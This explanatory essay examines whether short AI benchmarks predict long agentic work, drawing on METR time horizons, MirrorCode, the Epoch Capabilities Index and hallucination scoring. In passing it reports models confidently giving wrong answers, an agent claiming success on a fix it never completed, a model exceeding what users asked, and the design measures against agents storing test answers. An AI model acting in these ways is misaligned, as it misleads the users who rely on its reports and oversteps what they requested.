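Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. METR's assumption held up well outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so the correction matters mostly for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes.

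Another objection is that only a few tasks decide a new model's result. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths at the time, most of them security puzzles and machine-learning problems. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Developers train heavily on both kinds of work for commercial reasons, so a model's horizon can grow quickly without the same improvement in other work, such as maintaining a large accounting system.

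### Why METR ran out of tasks

Kwa and colleagues projected that a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Progress since then has been faster than the seven-month doubling trend. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 requires 3.4 doublings, which would take less than two years even at the seven-month rate.

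The wide interval shows that METR no longer had enough long tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent can do and many that it can't. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% at or beyond the edge of the data, and failing three of those tasks instead of two can change the interval's upper limit by days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* makes this point about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in the year might have been real or a statistical artefact. METR's own David Rein described the measurement as "extremely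 noisy."

Marcus makes a fair point that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level, and that requiring 80% would leave plenty of room. If the usual ratio held, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of three or four hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. Requiring 80% would only postpone the problem, however, because 80% horizons have been doubling about as fast as 50% horizons.

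METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges the need for longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. If half of all attempts failed, as happened with the original longer tasks, getting three successful attempts at a single 40-hour task would take about six attempts and up to 240 hours of skilled labour. A hundred such tasks could take nearly ten times as many hours as the whole original study. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty, which METR relies on, is not guaranteed to continue past 30 hours.

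METR added no further models to the chart after Mythos, but in November 2026 it published a new round of measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are advancing fast and are harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful.

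### Rebuilding whole programs

Existing software makes very long tasks easier to create. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* presents a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. For example, if the documentation is unclear about how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the original on one to find out.

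The 25 target programs range from Unix utilities to interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, since an agent with access to all of them could store the right answers in a table. It also moves the finished code to a separate computer before scoring, so the agent's program cannot call the original.

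In Epoch's best-known example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, a much less precise figure than METR's timings. The attempt still counted as a failure because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on an obscure command for changing dates. Requiring every test to pass makes scores easy to interpret, but it can hide work that a customer would accept.

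Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark in June 2026 with 56% of tasks solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model could yet rebuild the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Epoch's leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days and omits the small programs, so its scores are not comparable with those in the original MirrorCode paper.

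The programs are open-source, so models have probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs with no sign of it, but had failed on others they seemed to have memorised. This suggests memorisation isn't the main reason they succeeded, although Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode also gives the agent a complete and accurate specification, which programmers rarely have. The agent doesn't have to work out what the customer wants or whether a feature is worth building. Success on MirrorCode is strong evidence that a model can keep a large program coherent over days of work, but much weaker evidence that it could decide what the program should do.

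### Partial credit for unfinished work

METR and Epoch both count a nearly finished job as a failure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each job into parts and award credit for each one. Their benchmark has 46 tasks, many of which start from a deliberately broken project that the agent must repair from a command line. One project checks cell counts in microscope images, and another detects flood damage in satellite pictures. When the agent stops or runs out of time, a program gives each part a score r between 0 and 1 and combines them using weights w:

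```
R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)
```

Suppose a task has four parts and the agent scores 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. With equal weights, R is 2.8/4, or 0.70. If the last part is the final goal and counts double, R falls to 2.8/5, or 0.56. Li and colleagues treat a task as solved if R is at least 0.95, which allows only a small flaw.

In the October 2026 version, xAI's Grok 4.5 came first among 17 models, solving 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved seven, or 15.2%. When a perfect score was required, Grok's result fell to 19.6%, and ten models solved no tasks. Because there are so few tasks, the 95% margin of error on Grok's 28.3% is about 13 percentage points.

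Partial credit captures progress that a simple pass rate leaves out. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the 0.95 threshold, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but had five of these near misses, one of them at 0.94. A developer comparing two models that solve no tasks can learn more from their partial scores than from their pass rates. For a user, a repair that is 90% complete might save most of a day or be worthless, depending on which part is missing.

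The low pass rates partly reflect the time limit. Each run could last at most 90 minutes, and the average was 88.9. An agent that needs three hours for a task gets credit only for what it finishes before the limit, and the task will usually count as unsolved. The benchmark therefore rewards speed as well as persistence. Its difficulty also depends on one model, because Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro but solvable in principle. "Long" refers to the agent's own work, which averaged about 239 rounds of action per task, so the scores can't be converted into a time horizon.

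Tasks with partial credit also take more work to build, because every part needs its own checks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the successor, automates much of the construction on the grounds that collecting and checking reference solutions becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. METR had the same difficulty with human timings.

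## The view that short tests track one general ability

Long tasks are expensive to build, and their results are noisy. A short test takes minutes, and a program can grade it. If the models that do best on short tests also do best at long work, a developer or buyer can use short tests to predict how well a model will do on long tasks.

Employers already use short tests to gauge people's general ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one kind of mental test tended to score well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* strongly predicts job performance across occupations, even though the tests do not resemble the jobs.

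On this view, a science question can help predict how well an AI model will handle a day of debugging, even if the two tasks look nothing alike, as long as both draw on the same ability. A large set of short tests might even predict a model's performance on its next long task better than a few dozen earlier long tasks would, because luck matters less over thousands of questions.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

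The best-known attempt to measure such an ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. It uses a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) to compare models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a shorter account of the method, likens it to chess ratings. Chess players and puzzles both have ratings, so two players who have solved different puzzles can still be compared.

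Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the model's score:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))
```

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steeper when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

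Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, with difficulties of 140 and 155. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the first and 27% on the second. Another model has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its capability at 145. A third has taken only the harder one and scored 50%, so its capability is 155. The last two models have no test in common, but the method can still rank them if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder one is than the other.

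Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer starts with rough guesses and adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included no information about release dates or computing power. The data do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version estimates the same three quantities with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each.

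Predictions based on one number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They could not have been this accurate if each model had its own unrelated mix of strengths and weaknesses.

### Evidence that scores rise together

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's write-up swaps the last two figures in one passage, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

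Principal component analysis gives a similar result. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical share for human mental tests.

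Every benchmark listed for Epoch's first component has a positive weight, and GPQA Diamond has the largest, at 0.30. The coding test Aider polyglot has a weight of 0.29, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software, has 0.23. GPQA Diamond is thus a good indicator of the common factor, though not a uniquely good one. Epoch estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the common pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

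Neither result shows that short tests predict long work. The best evidence that they do is the link between capability and time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then used it to predict the horizons of the others. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). It puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes and GPT-5's at about three hours, while METR originally estimated 5.4 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

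The ECI includes SWE-bench Verified and other agentic benchmarks as well as short tests, so part of its success at predicting time horizons may come from those. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam that involves no programming, provides a cleaner comparison. Its scores alone gave an R² of 0.75, above the median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are much closer to METR's, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high figure is easy to get by chance.

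### Comparing models of the same age

Almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. Epoch AI's correlations include METR's time horizons, which cover both models, and Epoch warns that benchmarks covering such long periods will tend to correlate for this reason alone.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Two models come out each year for three years, and each year's pair beats all earlier models on both of two tests, but the tests always rank the two models within a pair in opposite order. The rank correlation between the tests is still 0.83, higher than Epoch's median. A buyer choosing between the latest two models could not rely on one test to predict which does better on the other.

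Krakauer tried to remove this effect using 19 models and five short benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and GPQA Diamond. Release date alone explained 72% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, leaving how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date, and correlated these differences across benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Models that score above the trend on one of these tests therefore still tend to do so on the others.

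Even with a correlation of 0.71, two tests will often rank models differently. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen models on one test will also be better on the other about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two leading models with similar scores, the figure will be closer to 50%. Some of the agreement may also come from differences in size, since developers that spend more computing power on training tend to get models that are better at everything. And all five benchmarks are single-shot tests, so Krakauer's result shows only that scores on short tests correlate with each other.

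The common factor may also be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later models. Krakauer links the decline to models that specialise in reasoning. But the last group contains only four models, and random scores for so few would often produce a common factor that captured about as much of the variation. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

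### What the main factor leaves out

The second component in Epoch's analysis is directly relevant to long tasks. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.35 |
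| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic work, and worse at advanced mathematics and vision, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, with GPT-5 last. Burnham, the researcher who wrote the analysis, showed the list to a colleague, who said "it's Claude", and Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

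The component is only borderline significant, meaning it is barely larger than one would expect from random data. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern by another method, though their data overlap with Burnham's. They looked at where scores differed from what the single number predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities.

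Krakauer, too, looked at what remains after removing the main factor. GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics were positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and short programs, while the correlation between GPQA Diamond and school arithmetic was −0.80. Some negative correlation is unavoidable, because removing the common factor leaves differences that roughly cancel out. For five equally variable benchmarks, this makes the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping of benchmarks is therefore more informative than the negative signs. But the grouping was partly unstable, since the correlation between GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics fell from 0.92 in one group of models to 0.13 in the next.

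The differences also appear among recent models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics score of 170 therefore does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170.

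In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the leading models of September 2026. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Someone choosing a model for programming by its general score would therefore have picked Astra, despite its lower software engineering score.

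These gaps are small but not negligible. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six points between Astra's mathematics and software scores equal about five months of progress. Astra's two-point lead on the general index equals less than two months. At five points per doubling, a two-point lead would predict a time horizon about 32% longer, a difference much too small for METR's tasks to confirm. A two-point lead is also within the index's usual uncertainty. For example, the 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

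A gap of ten points, by contrast, would correspond to two doublings, or a fourfold difference, in time horizon, and a specialism worth a few points would be unlikely to reverse it. The single number is therefore good for telling one generation of models from the next, but poor for ranking rivals within a generation. A place at the top of the index also does not guarantee good professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee, including the two that top the ECI.

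### One ability, or everything at once

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would explain why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each one takes its own work. Scores rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once.

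AI ability has been narrow at some times and more general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but results would differ on tasks that no developer has trained for. Suppose a port wants an agent to match cargo lists against customs forms in a format used nowhere else. In the deep world, a model ten ECI points ahead should do this better too, so the port can rely on published scores. In the contingent world, published scores are a poor guide to this job because no developer has trained for it, and the port would have to test the models on its own forms. A bank that wants help with Python code could use the scores in either world, since every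 developer trains heavily on Python.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham sees better evidence in developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, since they would have less reason to spend this way if general improvement were enough. But such training might also carry over well to other fields, in which case the spending would be compatible with a deep ability.

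One way to check whether short tests track one general ability would be to give models an unusual test that has not leaked into their training data and see whether their scores follow the general index. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which tests would be unusual for a model. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would make one general ability look less likely than it is.

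By August 2026, Epoch AI had some early results of this kind. Models had improved at puzzles based on a game, which Epoch has not named, that developers probably did not train them on. On MirrorCode, they did nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results favour the deep reading, at least for tasks that a program can check. Epoch is less sure how far improvement carries over to tasks that are harder to verify, including much office work.

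ARC-AGI-3 seems to be evidence against this view. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it two months after GPT-5.6 had failed most of it, although Astra scores only four ECI points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump looks more like the result of specific work on this kind of game, in the model or in the software around it, than of general improvement. But the games may require some skill that models either have or lack, in which case a small general improvement could have been enough to solve nearly all of them.

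Epoch's researchers have also suggested that gains on the ECI may largely reflect how much text a model can reason over without losing coherence. If so, that would explain why performance on short tests correlates with performance on long tasks, since a hard proof and a long repair both require the model to keep track of many earlier steps. The reason for the correlation is still an open question.

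Progress need not be slow in the contingent world, where scores rise together because developers work on many fields. Developers can keep raising all the scores as long as they can afford the data and computing power. But a fall in investment would slow progress in many fields at once, and any field that developers neglected would not improve just because others did.

### A scale without equal units

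According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but the size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, and the scores themselves don't show that this is right.

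Other curves fit about as well as the standard one. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line that levels off at the top and bottom had an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the standard curve. Switching curves would change the distances between models but hardly affect their order. Lewis also found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their simple ranks, so the index adds little independently checkable information beyond the ranking.

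On the original index, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as many points as GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that scores for the older models were too sparse to be reliable, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the improvement less noticeable. Lewis argues instead that distances on the index never had a fixed meaning.

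Benchmarks also change because test makers design new ones to separate current models. Since 2024, many have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which newer models are trained to do well. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. This change in tests may explain some of the acceleration in progress that the ECI shows in 2024. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but they also combine easy short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply, so the two trends may share a flaw. Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive.

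The objection does little to weaken the claim that models which rank higher on short tests usually rank higher on long tasks, because that claim concerns only order. It is a bigger problem for forecasts. The rule of five points per doubling links two scales whose units both depend on modelling choices, and it held for the models available when Epoch launched the index. Applying it to a model 30 points ahead of GPT-5 would mean extrapolating well beyond the data.

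### More than one axis

Some results do not fit on a single scale. In 2025, o3 far outscored skilled people working outside their own field on GPQA Diamond, but it solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which members of the public usually solved. One number cannot place o3 both above and below an ordinary person. The ECI avoids this problem by including only AI models, which resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

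The usual solution in educational testing is to give each test-taker several abilities and each test a separate weight for each of them. With two abilities, the formula becomes:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)))
```

Here C₁ might be scientific knowledge and C₂ the ability to carry a job through to the end. The weights a₁ and a₂ show how much each ability matters for a particular test, and d is the test's difficulty. Suppose one model has abilities of 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3. An index that averages the two abilities gives both models a 2. On a science exam with weights of 1 and 0 and a difficulty of 2, the first model scores 73% and the second 27%. On a long task with weights of 0 and 1 and the same difficulty, the scores are reversed.

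Estimating more axes requires more data. Ho and colleagues averaged about seven scores per model, which is reasonable for estimating one number but thin for three or four. Different sets of axes may also fit the same scores equally well, and the analyst has to decide what each axis means. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software are a simpler compromise, because people choose the categories in advance. But Epoch scales all these scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software over the long run.

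The two-ability formula also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable for an exam, where a student who has forgotten an equation can sometimes derive it. It is less plausible for a day's work on the online shop's payment system, where knowing more physics doesn't help an agent that forgets which files it has changed. Another kind of model multiplies the chances of success for each ability instead of adding the abilities. If an agent has a 95% chance of understanding the fault and a 30% chance of keeping track of its repairs, its chance of finishing the job is about 29%, and perfect understanding would raise that only to 30%.

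## The view that sustained work needs abilities short tests leave out

People who doubt that short tests predict performance on long tasks think those tasks require many abilities that exam questions hardly test, including keeping track of repairs. Exam questions hardly test these abilities because the person who wrote the question has already done the work that requires them.

The invented hydrogen question came with instructions to include the electron's spin and ignore the spin of the nucleus. A physicist studying a real spectrum must decide whether the nucleus matters at the instrument's precision, whether a faint extra line comes from hydrogen or from an impurity in the lamp, and whether counting lines is worth the time. The question writer made these decisions in advance by choosing the problem, supplying the facts, removing the ambiguity and listing four answers, one of which is right.

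On a podcast from Epoch AI, Burnham accepted that GPQA doesn't measure how much a model would help a working scientist, since it was never meant to. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was more concerned. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected a model that scored 50% on questions like GPQA's to change the economy far more than such models did. Adamczewski suspects that real long tasks are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

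### High scores and modest effects

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, uses the term "utility problem" for the mismatch between AI's test results and its economic effect. AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on bar exams and reached gold-medal level at mathematics olympiads, yet GDP figures showed little change. Yao blames two testing habits. Testers usually have the agent work alone from the first instruction to the final score, whereas a customer-service worker talks with the customer throughout the job. They also run each task separately and average the results, so an agent gains nothing from having done a similar task before. According to Yao, these habits did little harm while models were weak, because almost any gain in intelligence made the models more useful.

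Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). One of his explanations concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Developers choose these tasks, and may take inspiration from the benchmarks because they want good scores on launch day. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will overstate their usefulness.

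Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and added that today's models are like the first student, only more so.

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, since enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. The two students might be equally skilled on the day of the contest, but one needed more practice to get there. That difference matters more in a job where they keep facing situations nobody prepared them for.

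Specific failures are better evidence for this view than the economic figures or Sutskever's account of how developers choose their training tasks. The economic figures are weak evidence because new technology takes time to spread. Burnham thinks that even if progress had stopped at GPT-4, businesses would have needed a long time to work out how to use it. Sutskever's account is partly hearsay, and he offered it only as a possible explanation.

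### What the agent has to do for itself

An agent must first find the information it needs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents *General AgentBench*, which makes this harder by giving agents one large set of tools for searching, coding, customer service and other work. Most benchmarks supply only the tools a task requires. On everyday web-browsing tasks, about half of the tool calls by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went to tools meant for other kinds of work, and its score fell from 42% to 32%. But the larger set sometimes helped. An agent with only web search took six rounds to find a particular language model and learned little about it, while one with the full set found a tool that searched a library of models directly and returned the details.

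Long jobs also require setting subgoals that nobody has stated, whereas an exam question specifies exactly what to do. Yao encountered this problem in 2019 when training a language model to play text adventures. The agent, which chose among moves such as opening a chest with a key, needed millions of steps of practice to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't carry over to the next. A person reasons that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that a locked chest might contain one, and so goes to the chest first, even though the game never tells players to find a weapon.

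An agent must keep track of what it has done as the record of its work grows. Li, Ming and colleagues made agents continue until that record reached a set length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 49% of tool-use tasks at 64,000 tokens but only 30% at 128,000. Agents often failed in a long run at a task they had solved in a shorter one. The researchers think the accumulated history interfered with the agents' original reasoning, though chance also played a part because every run started from scratch. Longer runs sometimes improved results, as when the search score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 5% at 64,000 tokens to 20% at 112,000.

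A single answer also rarely shows whether a model can notice and undo a mistake. Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to apologise and introduce a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. General AgentBench gives a measured example, in which Qwen3-235B made four attempts at each coding task. At least one attempt was correct for 40% of the tasks, but when the model compared its attempts and picked the one it judged best, its choice was correct for only 30%. A single attempt was correct for 22%, so the model achieved less than half of the possible gain.

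People also learn from earlier attempts. Yao gives the example of a Google engineer who gets better at fixing faults in the company's code as they get to know it, while an agent fixes many faults in the same code without getting to know it better. In the online shop, an agent might spend an hour on Monday discovering that the test database silently rejects refunds, then another hour rediscovering it on Tuesday because it saved no notes. A benchmark that runs every task separately cannot detect this weakness, even if each task takes a week.

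Finally, an agent must know when it has finished. The agent in the shop might fix the double charges on the website and report success, even though the phone app has the same fault in separate code. Stopping too late is also a failure. In November 2026, thezvi complained that GPT-6.2 Astra often did more than the user had asked.

MirrorCode agents have an easier task because they can compare their program's output with the original's. Adamczewski thinks such an exact specification helps a model track how much work remains and so keep working far beyond the limit of its context window. Length alone may therefore be less of an obstacle than deciding what the finished work should look like.

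### Admitting ignorance

A multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 150 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The first leaves the remaining 48 blank and scores 76%. The second guesses at random on those 48, gets about 12 right, and scores 82%. It knows no more than the first, and anyone relying on its answers has to deal with about 36 errors.

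*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis that scores ignorance differently. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer earns nothing. The score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half. Under this rule, the model that left 48 questions blank would score 76 and the guesser 64.

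The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. For GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the rate was 59% in November 2026. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra's problem isn't a lack of knowledge, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

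Two models that know about the same amount can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the combined scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The two models would look nearly equal on accuracy alone, although the comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions between the two tests.

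A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon's results show that a model can combine a low rate with high accuracy, but the two do not always go together. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's model had a record-low rate of 22% but scored nine points below the leaders on a general index.

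AA-Omniscience is a single-shot test, so short tests can measure whether a model admits ignorance if the scoring allows it. Artificial Analysis even has a multiple-choice test that lets models decline to answer. GPQA does not measure this because of how testers score it, whereas no scoring rule would make it measure whether a model can keep track of its files. It is less clear how far AA-Omniscience results carry over to long work. For example, a model that declines to guess an obscure legal date may still report that it has fixed a fault it could never reproduce.

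### Static tests and agentic work in ten models

Li, Ming and colleagues also compared static tests with agentic work directly. They gave ten models three tests of how well they handle long texts, in which the model receives all the material at once and cannot act on anything. They compared the results with the models' scores on General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks from existing benchmarks. The table gives each model's average on both.

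| Model | Static long-text tests | General AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.8 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.8 | 32.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.2 | 26.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the static tests and sixth on the agentic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points lower than Gemini on the static tests and almost 13 points higher on the agentic tasks. Correlations between the gaps separating pairs of models on the two kinds of test were consistently weak, and weakest for coding and tool use. One static test, which requires tracking repeated references through a long text, correlated moderately with the reasoning tasks. Those tasks are the least agentic part of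 the benchmark and mostly involve finding and combining figures in long documents.

Ten models are too few to show how weak the link is. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 0.46, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raises it to 0.70, and removing GPT-5 lowers it to 0.21. Comparing the 45 possible pairs of models doesn't solve this, because each model appears in nine of them.

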